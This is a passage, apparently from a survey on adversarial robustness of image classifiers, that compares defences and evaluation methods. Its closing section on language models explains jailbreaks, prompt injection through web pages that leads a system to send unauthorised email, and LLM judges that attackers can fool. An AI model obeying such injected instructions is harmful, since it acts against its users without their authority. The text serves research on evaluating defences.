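PAT classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the next best network. Nearly all of this gain came from resisting the warping and recolouring attacks. The network trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations did slightly better than PAT against the other three. On clean images, PAT's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinarily trained network, but the ordinary network's accuracy was no more than 2.4% under any of the attacks.

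The last column is an adaptive test, since LPA searches for images within a perceptual limit like the one used in training. LPA reduced PAT's accuracy to 2.4%, and no network in the comparison did better. On CIFAR-10, the best result under LPA was 9.8%. So PAT generalised fairly well to several kinds of milder attack, but it did not become robust to the worst images within the kind of limit it was trained on.

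Visible changes, such as adversarial patches, may lie outside the set altogether, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning the set from examples

For some changes, such as fog or evening light, nobody can write down a convenient formula, but it is easy to collect examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version of the same scene. The generator g takes an image x and a list of latent coordinates z, and returns an altered version of x. The perturbation set is

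$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

This is a norm ball in the latent space, which the generator turns into a set of pictures. The defender can then use existing methods with little change. Projected gradient descent searches over z instead of the pixels, and randomized smoothing adds noise to z. Any resulting certificate covers every picture the generator can make from x within the certified radius, but not a real change in the weather that the generator cannot reproduce.

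Wong and Kolter therefore set out two tests of a learned set of altered images. First, the set should contain a close approximation of every real altered image. Second, random samples from the set should be likely to resemble real alterations. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, the kind of generator they use, will do well on both tests if it is trained well enough. Neither test requires every image in the set to keep its true label. A set of all possible images would pass the first test, and the second checks typical samples, whereas an attacker looks for unusual ones.

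In their main experiment, they trained the generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 common corruptions, including types of blur and weather effects, and held out three others. They also searched the learned set for the worst case, at budgets based on how far real corruptions typically lie from the centre of the latent space. Half of these corruptions lie within 3.9 of the centre, and three-quarters within 10.2.

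| Training | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ pixel ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
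| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on the learned set raised accuracy on the new corruptions to almost 90% and barely lowered accuracy on clean images. Random samples worked nearly as well as adversarial search. Searching for the worst case helped mainly at the largest budget, where it raised accuracy from 43.4% to 55.6%.

Neither kind of test shows how the network would do against an attacker who searched outside the learned set. The new corruptions were outside the training data, but nobody had chosen them to fool the network. The worst cases were adversarial, but they came from the same generator as the training images.

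Wong and Kolter also applied the method to lighting, using 1,000 scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The network had to identify the material at each point in the picture. Under the worst lighting in the largest set, adversarial training on the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under ordinary changes of lighting, adversarial training was slightly less accurate, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

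The method can cover only changes for which a defender has examples, so it suits changes in fog and lighting, which already occur, better than an attack nobody has thought of yet.

### Training on generated images

A general image generator offers more variety and does not need paired examples. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleGAN, whose internal variables affect different aspects of a picture. In a bedroom generator, some "style" variables control the viewpoint, others the furniture, and others the colours and materials. Separate "noise" variables control small details.

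The attack generates a picture and then adjusts these variables to fool the classifier F. If s stands for the style variables, each step is

$$s\leftarrow s-0.004\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(F(g(s,\eta)),c)\big),$$

where η is the noise variables, J is the loss and c is the class that F considered least likely at the start. A similar rule changes the noise variables in steps of 0.2. For training, Poursaeed and colleagues alter a few layers of the generator at a time, so that the network sees both coarse and fine changes. They mix the results with an equal number of clean images.

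They put no norm limit on the pixels, but they keep a training image only if it fools the classifier within ten steps. Each style variable can therefore move by at most 0.04, and each noise variable by at most 2. Like Wong and Kolter's limit, this one applies to the latent variables, but it follows from the step size and the number of steps.

The limit is there because longer searches are more likely to produce pictures that people cannot recognise. Human workers checked 4,800 altered pictures of scenes, cars and cats. Their majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of them, so it was reasonable to keep the original labels. The match was lower, between 84% and 91%, for the generated digits, house numbers and faces in Song and colleagues' main tests.

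The case is less clear for faces, which the classifier had to label as male or female. In the 2019 paper, Poursaeed and colleagues observe that some altered women's faces look more masculine and that some men lose their beards. The workers did not label these faces. If people would have labelled some of the altered faces differently from the originals, training with the original labels would teach the network to ignore a real change.

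On the scene photographs, the defence raised clean accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5% and accuracy on the altered images from 0.0% to 78.4%. The 0.0% follows from the method, because the attack continues until the original network makes a mistake. The paper does not state whether the 78.4% comes from a fresh attack on the retrained network. If it comes from the images already altered to fool the original network, it shows only that retraining corrected the original network's mistakes.

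The comparison with other attacks is more useful. PGD here is the usual attack inside a pixel norm ball.

| Training | Clean | Generated images | PGD | Warping | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PAT | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |

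Poursaeed and colleagues report a mean accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for their method and 36.5% for PAT. The two means cover different attacks, because each excludes the attack that network was trained on. On the three attacks that neither network had trained on (PGD, warping and recolouring), the means are 46.5% and 43.0%. Their network's advantage is clearer on clean images, where it was 17 points ahead.

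The last column may also be too favourable to both. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT against two perceptual attacks on ImageNet-100. It scored 29.2% against the weaker one and 2.4% against the stronger one, LPA. The 30.1% in this table is much closer to the first score, although the datasets differ. Running LPA against the network trained on generated images would be a better test.

The quality of the generator also matters. When Poursaeed and colleagues retrained classifiers on the images from Song and colleagues' attack, accuracy on such images rose from 13–16% to about 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that these older images were less realistic, partly because the search required two classifiers to disagree about each one.

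### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure leave the classifier unchanged. They begin by mixing the image with random noise,

$$\tilde{x}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,n,$$

where n is standard Gaussian noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise. The defender does not have to choose an attack to train on, and the same purifier can protect many classifiers.

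The method relies on the noise hiding the attacker's changes while leaving enough of the picture for the diffusion model to rebuild. With a = 0.9, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 0.03, about a tenth of the noise. The denoising steps are unlikely to restore it, since natural pictures do not contain such patterns.

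Recolouring a car might change the same pixels by 0.5, which shrinks only to 0.47. This change is larger than the noise and consistent across the whole car, so the diffusion model can easily recover the new colour. Cars come in many colours, so the new one is still realistic and denoising should leave it in place. Adding more noise could remove the colour, but it would start to remove the car as well. Purification has no explicit perturbation set, but in practice the noise level limits what it can remove. This fits DiffPure's poor results against recoloured and diffusion-generated photographs.

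Attackers can also adapt to the purifier by treating it and the classifier as one function and calculating how each pixel affects the final answer. Doing this through every denoising step at once takes a lot of memory, so they work backwards through a few steps at a time. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from June 2026, lists this technique among the established methods for attacking image models.

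The survey also covers four newer diffusion-based defences, three for text classifiers and one for a language model that also accepts images. These are the only diffusion-based defences in its catalogue of 50 papers, which includes 18 diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers, ten on vision-language models (which take both pictures and text) and four on text models. The imbalance arises partly because the survey leaves out DiffPure and its successors. Even so, with only four published diffusion-based attacks on text models, the text defences have faced much less of this kind of testing than image classifiers have. According to the survey, researchers could transfer the method of working backwards through a purifier to text.

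Defences for text classifiers also need a defined set of allowed changes. A defender can list the words that an attacker may replace with synonyms, instead of using a norm ball over pixels. Wong and Kolter include word substitutions among the sets that researchers can define exactly. A list of synonyms would not cover a complete rewrite with the same meaning.

### Every image that people can label

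None of these defences is claimed to handle every image that people can label. Laidlaw and colleagues leave that problem aside, and Poursaeed and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to even define a provable defence against unrestricted attacks. Qin and Uesato's perfect score in the warm-up to the bird-and-bicycle contest was against fixed attacks.

Defenders could try to approach the full set by combining smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, warping and recolouring attacks, using whichever was most effective on each image. The network classified 21.4% of images correctly under all four, compared with at most 4.6% for networks trained on any one of them. But its accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 25.7%, while a network trained on that attack alone reached 49.0%. Its accuracy against LPA, which it had not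 trained on, was 1.1%.

Training on generated images comes closest to covering the full range, because each search starts from a new random image instead of a photograph in the dataset. Together, the sets around these starting points could include almost anything the generator can produce. But a generator trained on photographs of bedrooms will not produce a pencil sketch of a bedroom, which people could label just as easily.

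These methods are especially hard to apply to attacks that begin with a written description. Hu and colleagues allow the attacker any image that matches the text, with no reference image, so there is no x from which to measure a distance and no S(x) to search. They also treat the set of matching images as unknown, so the attacking algorithm has to approximate it with a diffusion model. A defender would have to cover all of this unknown set, whereas the attacker needs only one image from it.

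A larger set can also make a network ignore more changes that alter the true label, as happened with norm balls on MNIST. All the training methods above assume that every image in S(x) has the same true label. This assumption is safe for a small rotation but becomes harder to check as the set grows.

### An objective against excessive invariance

Very few defences aim directly at Type I attacks. Tang and colleagues retrained a face recogniser on them, and Rauter and colleagues did the same for digits, but both needed altered images with new labels. Jacobsen and colleagues tried to remove the underlying fault, excessive invariance, by changing what the network learns from ordinary training data. They describe their method as the first designed specifically for this purpose.

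An ordinary network discards information as it processes an image, and the discarded information can't be inspected afterwards. Jacobsen and colleagues use an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can be run backwards to recover the exact image. For a digit of 784 pixels, such a network would have ten class scores, $z_s$, and 774 other outputs, $z_n$. Only the class scores decide the answer. If the digit's shape affects $z_n$ but not $z_s$, the shape is a missing feature.

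They tested for this by training a second classifier to predict the digit from $z_n$ alone. When the network was trained in the usual way, this second classifier was more accurate than the network's class scores, although the network did not use $z_n$ to classify. An attacker could exploit this by keeping $z_s$ from one image, taking $z_n$ from another and running the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. This worked for almost any pair of digits.

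The new objective trains the network and the second classifier against each other:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\theta_n}\ \big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_{\theta_n}(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss, which falls as the class scores give more probability to the correct label y. The second term rises as the second classifier, q, gets better at finding the label in the unused outputs, $z_n$. The network is trained to lower this term by removing information about the class from those outputs. If $z_n$ identified the digit with certainty, the term would be close to 0. If $z_n$ contained no information about ten equally common digits, q could do no better than give each a probability of 0.1, and the term would be about −2.3. An invertible network cannot discard anything, so information about the class that leaves $z_n$ must be available through $z_s$. A further term encourages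 the two groups of outputs to be independent.

After this training, the second classifier did poorly, and swapping $z_n$ between images changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The swap is an adaptive attack in that it uses the defended network's own inverse, but it does not search for the most damaging combination.

Jacobsen and colleagues also measured how much the objective reduced reliance on planted clues. They used their extra-pixel test and another in which each digit had its own background texture during training but a random one during testing.

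| Network and training | Error without the extra pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, usual loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, usual loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

They emphasise the total improvement of up to 38 points, but part of it comes from the change of network. With the same invertible network, the new objective lowered the error by 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. The remaining errors are large for a task as easy as reading digits.

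The approach may be hard to extend to photographs. The architecture itself is workable: on ImageNet, an invertible network trained in the usual way had a 29.5% error rate, compared with 24.7% for a standard ResNet-50. But the tests of the new objective used MNIST digits, and the objective depends on the second classifier finding whatever information about the class remains in the unused outputs. That is likely to be much harder for photographs because they produce far more unused outputs.

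Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the class scores keep all the information about the label after the data changes, provided that the unused outputs contain none of it during training and do not become more informative later. The second condition is reasonable when the change removes a planted clue, but less safe against an attacker, who can look for images in which the unused outputs affect what people see.

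## What a norm-bounded robustness score says about security

A defence makes a system more secure only if it stops something a real attacker would do. Many defence papers cite security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018 that these papers rarely described a real attacker in detail. None of the plausible attackers that Gilmer and colleagues sketched had to stay inside a small norm ball.

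### Five kinds of attacker

They sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to submit.

| Setting | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that people cannot detect | No compelling example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
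| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to people | A banned visitor gets past a face-recognition camera while guards watch for odd behaviour |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain content | A spammer gets an advertisement past an email filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

An attacker limited to perturbations has to start from an input that someone else supplies, such as the broadcast of the match. In the other settings, attackers can choose or build their own inputs. Spammers, for example, design image advertisements from scratch, so there is no original picture to measure a distance from.

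The people who see the input also affect what the attacker can do. Viewers of the pirated match will put up with a visibly altered picture because they want the attacker to succeed. A disguise has to look natural to the guards, who want the attacker to fail, but it can make the attacker look like anybody.

The standard rules of defence papers are closest to the indistinguishable setting, but they match it poorly because a change that is hard to notice, such as shifting an image by one pixel, can still have a large norm. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to check.

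### Whether attackers need invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Subtlety may help an attacker deny the attack or repeat it for longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try a more obvious one or start from a different input.

The most common example in defence papers is a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could simply cover the sign or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, go missing from junctions and appear on people's shirts, and a self-driving car has to handle all of this safely. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists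 tiny perturbations but misreads ordinary signs more often.

They make similar arguments about other popular examples. An attacker might alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, but the bank can reverse the payment once a teller sees that the picture shows a smaller one. A driver who fools a traffic camera's software may still have to fool the person who reviews the photograph.

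The stop-sign argument is weaker when the attacker wants to go unnoticed. Somebody will probably report a missing sign, whereas a subtly altered one might mislead cars for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as an advantage of subtle attacks, not a requirement. They also accept that someone might still find a realistic case for the standard rules, and their search covered only the systems they knew of in 2018.

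### Submitting ordinary images until one fails

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. If it errs on a share q of such images and each try is independent, the average number of tries is

$$\frac{1}{q}.$$

A classifier with 95% clean accuracy misclassifies 5% of unmodified inputs, so an attacker who submits such inputs at random needs 20 tries on average to find an error. If a defence lowers clean accuracy to 90%, the average falls to 10 tries, and the chance of finding an error within ten tries rises from 40% to 65%.

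On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%. An attacker who submitted randomly chosen unmodified test images until one was misclassified would therefore need about 8 tries on average, down from about 21.

These averages matter most when the attacker has to experiment on the live system. If a social media service bans users after one rejected upload, the attacker has a 5% or 10% chance of success, depending on the classifier. But an attacker with a copy of the model can search in private and submit only an image that works, so halving the number of errors may make little difference.

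Not every attacker has this option. The boxing pirate has to stream one particular match. A spammer can choose among many messages, but they all have to advertise something, so the relevant error rate is the filter's error rate on advertisements.

A very low error rate is not enough protection against a skilled attacker. In experiments with two concentric spheres, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier got fewer than one in 100 million random points wrong. For that dataset, a classifier's error rate provably limits its $\ell_2$ robustness, so a defence could improve robustness substantially only by making far fewer errors. Nobody had shown that such a tight limit applies to photographs.

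### The case for studying small perturbations

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, takes a different view in it. He argues that the number of errors is usually the wrong measure of security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many different models.

The one-step gradient attack, for example, produces a single altered picture from each original. These pictures are a tiny share of all possible images, but most undefended networks misclassify them with very high probability. An attacker can therefore use this method to cause errors instead of waiting for them to happen by chance.

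Goodfellow recommends weighing clean and robust accuracy according to how often an attacker will be present. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, a classifier's expected accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,a+p\,r,$$

where a is its accuracy on clean images and r its accuracy under attack. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the leaderboard's website, provides numbers for an example. In late 2020 it listed these results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

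| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of attacked inputs at which it overtakes the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% | – |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 14.8% |
| Top of the leaderboard | 91.10% | 65.87% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from setting the two expected accuracies equal and solving for p. By this measure, three years of research made adversarial training worthwhile in many more situations. But the calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball. If an attack outside it reduces every network's accuracy to 0%, the undefended network is always the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

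Small perturbations also have scientific uses. Goodfellow regards studying them as basic research that may later help with security if it reveals something fundamental about how networks work. Carlini and colleagues note that a model can exceed human accuracy on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing under attack, so they treat robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning separate from performance. RobustBench lists other applications, including making networks easier to interpret and adapting them to new tasks.

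Gilmer and colleagues do not object to any of this. They suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

### When failure on the easier problem matters

Another defence of the standard rules is that a model which cannot withstand tiny changes has no hope against larger ones. This is true when the attacker really can make the tiny changes. Let A be the images in a norm ball and B the images that a stronger attacker can submit. If B contains everything in A, then for any classifier f and oracle O,

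$$\max_{x'\in A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq\mathcal{O}(x')\}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq\mathcal{O}(x')\}.$$

An error in the ball A is also an error in the larger set B. But the formula doesn't cover the images in B that lie outside A, so a classifier could be right about every image in the ball and wrong about a rotated copy just outside it.

A failure on a norm-bounded test may not be a security weakness if a real attacker cannot make every change the norm allows. Someone who alters a real stop sign cannot set each pixel in the car's camera, and a malware author cannot change the parts of a program that it needs to run. The score can also count errors that are not real failures. Some of the errors that Bartoldson and colleagues counted on CIFAR-10 were on images that most people put in the same wrong class as the network did.

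The argument is also about perfect robustness. Completely solving the harder problem would also solve the easier one, but current models only partly solve either. Among imperfect models, the one with the higher score inside the norm ball may do worse outside it.

In the guide to their software, Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An undefended network classified 74.4% of the foggy images correctly. Three networks with robust accuracies of 49.3%, 53.4% and 59.5% classified only 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly, respectively. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the benchmark's types of corruption. But a buyer who chose among these four networks by robust accuracy would have got one that performed much worse in fog than the undefended network.

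### What the score asserts

"Robust accuracy of X% at budget ε" means only that, for X% of the images in a particular test set, the classifier returned the original label for the unaltered image and for every altered version that particular attacks tried. Those attacks could change each image by at most ε in a particular norm.

A robust accuracy of 65.87% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images means that the network classified 6,587 of them correctly under attack. It does not mean that the network is safe from 65.87% of attackers, or that an attack has a 34.13% chance of working on any given image. An attacker who can choose among the test images will pick one of the 3,413 that the network got wrong.

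The figure is also an upper limit, because a stronger attack can lower it. In another example from the software guide, a network classifies 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack and 29 after an ordinary PGD attack. AutoAttack's improved version of PGD leaves 27 correct, and adding the version with a different loss leaves 26. The same network's measured robust accuracy thus falls from 58% to 52%.

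On the standard CIFAR-10 test, the record score at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the highest score in late 2020 was 80.53%.

The leaderboard has also exposed failures. Four of the published defences on the late 2020 list had robust accuracies below 2%. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only slightly under the stronger test, from the 45.8% they had originally reported to 44.04%. This is real progress on a well-defined problem, and it gives good reason to prefer some defences to others if an attacker is confined to the norm ball.

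### Suites of unforeseen attacks

To learn how a defence performs elsewhere, testers can use attacks that its designers did not train on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced a suite called ImageNet-UA for this purpose. It has six attacks:

- an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes
- Elastic, which warps the image
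- JPEG, which alters the compressed form of the image
- Fog and Snow, which add simulated weather
- Gabor, which covers the image with a striped texture

The weather attacks differ from ordinary weather tests because a search adjusts the fog or snow to fool the classifier. The snowflakes often become fainter during the search, yet this light snow causes more errors than heavy random snow.

Each attack runs at six strengths. Kang and colleagues chose the weakest so that it barely lowers the accuracy of a network trained against that attack. They stopped increasing the strength when such a network's accuracy fell below 25% or when the images began to confuse people.

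Raw accuracies would be hard to compare because some attacks are much stronger than others. The suite therefore compares each network with networks that were trained on the attack in question:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here Acc is the tested network's accuracy under attack A at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A achieved at that strength. If the six Acc values add up to 150 and the six ATA values to 300, the score for attack A is 50. The overall score is the average of the scores for the six attacks.

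Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100. The table shows some of their results, with budgets on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Average score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
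| $\ell_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Norm-bounded training tripled the average score even at a modest budget. But raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 4 to 16 improved the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks while lowering both accuracy on clean images and the average score against unforeseen attacks. A researcher who looked only at the $\ell_\infty$ score would have chosen the network trained at 16.

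The best network in the table was trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations. Laidlaw and colleagues later ran tests with a different set of attacks, and $\ell_2$ training also did better than $\ell_\infty$ training there. The choice of norm therefore seems to matter a lot for attacks outside the norm ball.

The ImageNet-UA scores may somewhat overstate the networks' robustness, because each attack is designed to produce a particular wrong answer, which is usually harder than producing any wrong answer. One of the six attacks is also norm-bounded, though in a norm that the networks in the table had not trained on.

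Later suites are larger but take a lot of computation to run. According to *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), one suite has 18 attacks, but its ImageNet evaluation used only eight, at three strengths each, to keep testing manageable. That makes 24 tests per network, fewer than the 36 in the 2019 suite. The paper also notes that little theory exists to predict which unforeseen attacks a defence will withstand. One method improves robustness to unforeseen attacks by penalising the network during training, but clean accuracy falls as the penalty grows, which makes the test-set attack easier.

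### Evidence for wider claims

A defence that performs well on several suites has better support than one with a single norm-bounded score, but different claims require different evidence.

| Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It resists kinds of change that its designers did not plan for | Held-out attacks, at several strengths, that the designers did not use for training or tuning | Designers can tune later models to a public suite |
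| It resists attackers who know how it works | Adaptive attacks that testers design after the defence is final | The result depends on the testers' skill and effort |
| The errors in its score are real errors | People relabel the attacked images | Labelling is slow, and people disagree about unclear images |
| It ignores harmless changes and notices real ones | Separate Type I and Type II error rates | Type I tests need images whose new class people have confirmed |
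| It rarely makes confident mistakes and is still useful | Error rate together with coverage, the share of inputs that it answers | Acceptable coverage depends on the application |

Held-out and adaptive attacks test different things. Gilmer and colleagues propose holding out whole families of changes that keep an image's content, and they consider this more reliable than repeated attempts to find the worst case. They acknowledge that this approach is unlikely to stop an intelligent attacker. A defence could pass the held-out test because nobody designed the images to exploit its weaknesses.

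Security also depends on whether the attacker or the defender has to act first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect the images it produces and train a detector on them. Gilmer and colleagues call a defence reactive if it can respond in this way and proactive if it has to be ready for attacks that come later. A detector that catches past attacks may be valuable for a spam filter that its owner updates every day, but catching them is weak evidence that the detector would stop attackers who can study it.

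An evaluation is suspect if a defence appears more robust against an attacker with full access to the model than against an outsider, because the first attacker can do everything the second can. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the stronger attack got stuck.

Networks with similar average scores can make very different errors. In Rauter and colleagues' digit experiment, adding class-changing images to adversarial training barely altered the average, but the network became better at detecting real changes of class and worse at resisting PGD. Someone worried mainly about real changes of class would have good reason to prefer that network. The certified network that disagreed with people about altered digits shows that a norm-bounded score cannot measure both error rates.

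Coverage, the share of images a model answers, matters because a model can avoid mistakes by abstaining. Suppose one model answers all of 1,000 attacked images and gets 100 wrong. Another abstains on 800 and gets 20 of the remaining 200 wrong. Both have a 10% error rate on the images they answer, but the second makes one-fifth as many mistakes and gives one-fifth as many correct answers.

In their bird-and-bicycle contest, Brown and colleagues limited how often a defence could abstain on clean images, but not on attacked ones. This rule suits a home assistant, which can ask its owner to confirm an unclear request, but is less suitable for a busy content filter, because an attacker could overwhelm its human reviewers with thousands of unclear images.

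### Language models without a norm

For language models, it is hard even to state a claim as precise as robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has become harder to define the problems in research on attacks and defences, to solve them and to evaluate the results. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, also did much of the work that exposed weak defences for image classifiers.

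Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that makes a language model produce harmful content despite its safeguards. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack. Researchers use a norm ball to ensure that the altered picture still shows a cat. But the developer of a language model wants it never to produce the harmful content, whatever the input, so a jailbreak attacker has no starting input to preserve and there is no obvious distance to limit. This attacker is close to what Gilmer and colleagues call unconstrained.

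An attack's success is also hard to define. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but people can disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. A simple rule would also count an attack as successful when the model only repeats harmful text the user supplied, which reveals nothing new.

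Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Such a judge can count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, and attackers may be able to fool it. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. A similar problem arises with learned image distances, where one network judges attacks on another.

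The search for the worst case is also weaker for text, because text consists of separate words and symbols that an attacker cannot adjust in tiny steps along a gradient. Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, write that people still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do. If that remains true, a fixed set of automatic attacks would be a poor substitute for AutoAttack, and a low measured success rate would be weak evidence of what a determined person could achieve.

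Comparisons over time are also difficult, because companies update many leading models without announcing the changes, so a tester who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. Testers also have to consider usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but worthless. This resembles the coverage problem for classifiers, but there is no single test set for measuring how much usefulness is lost to refusals.

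These difficulties are more severe for some kinds of attack than for others. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, hoping the system will follow them. Testers can often check directly whether the system did something unauthorised, such as sending an email. Success is then defined almost as clearly as it is for a wrong label, although the attacker can still use any text.

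For a model that accepts both pictures and text, a tester can still put a norm ball around the picture and measure how often small changes to it alter the model's behaviour. But the norm ball limits only changes to the picture, not the text, and the tester also has to decide which of the model's free-form answers count as failures.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has become harder to measure because it has finally turned to real security problems. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than find the right label for each input. They reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, so it is difficult to define what the model must never output or to test that it never does.

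A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they distinguish between failing less often on average and being secure in the worst case, and they see little improvement in the worst case. The average may be more useful to a company that wants to reduce everyday misuse, but the worst case matters more for harms so serious that even one successful attack is unacceptable.

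Some researchers recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. An attack on a real system can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific work, they favour narrow problems with clear rules, such as norm-bounded perturbations of images. For text, one possibility they mention is to limit how far an attacker may modify a sentence. This would make defences easier to compare, but a defence with a good score could still fail against an attacker who writes a new sentence.
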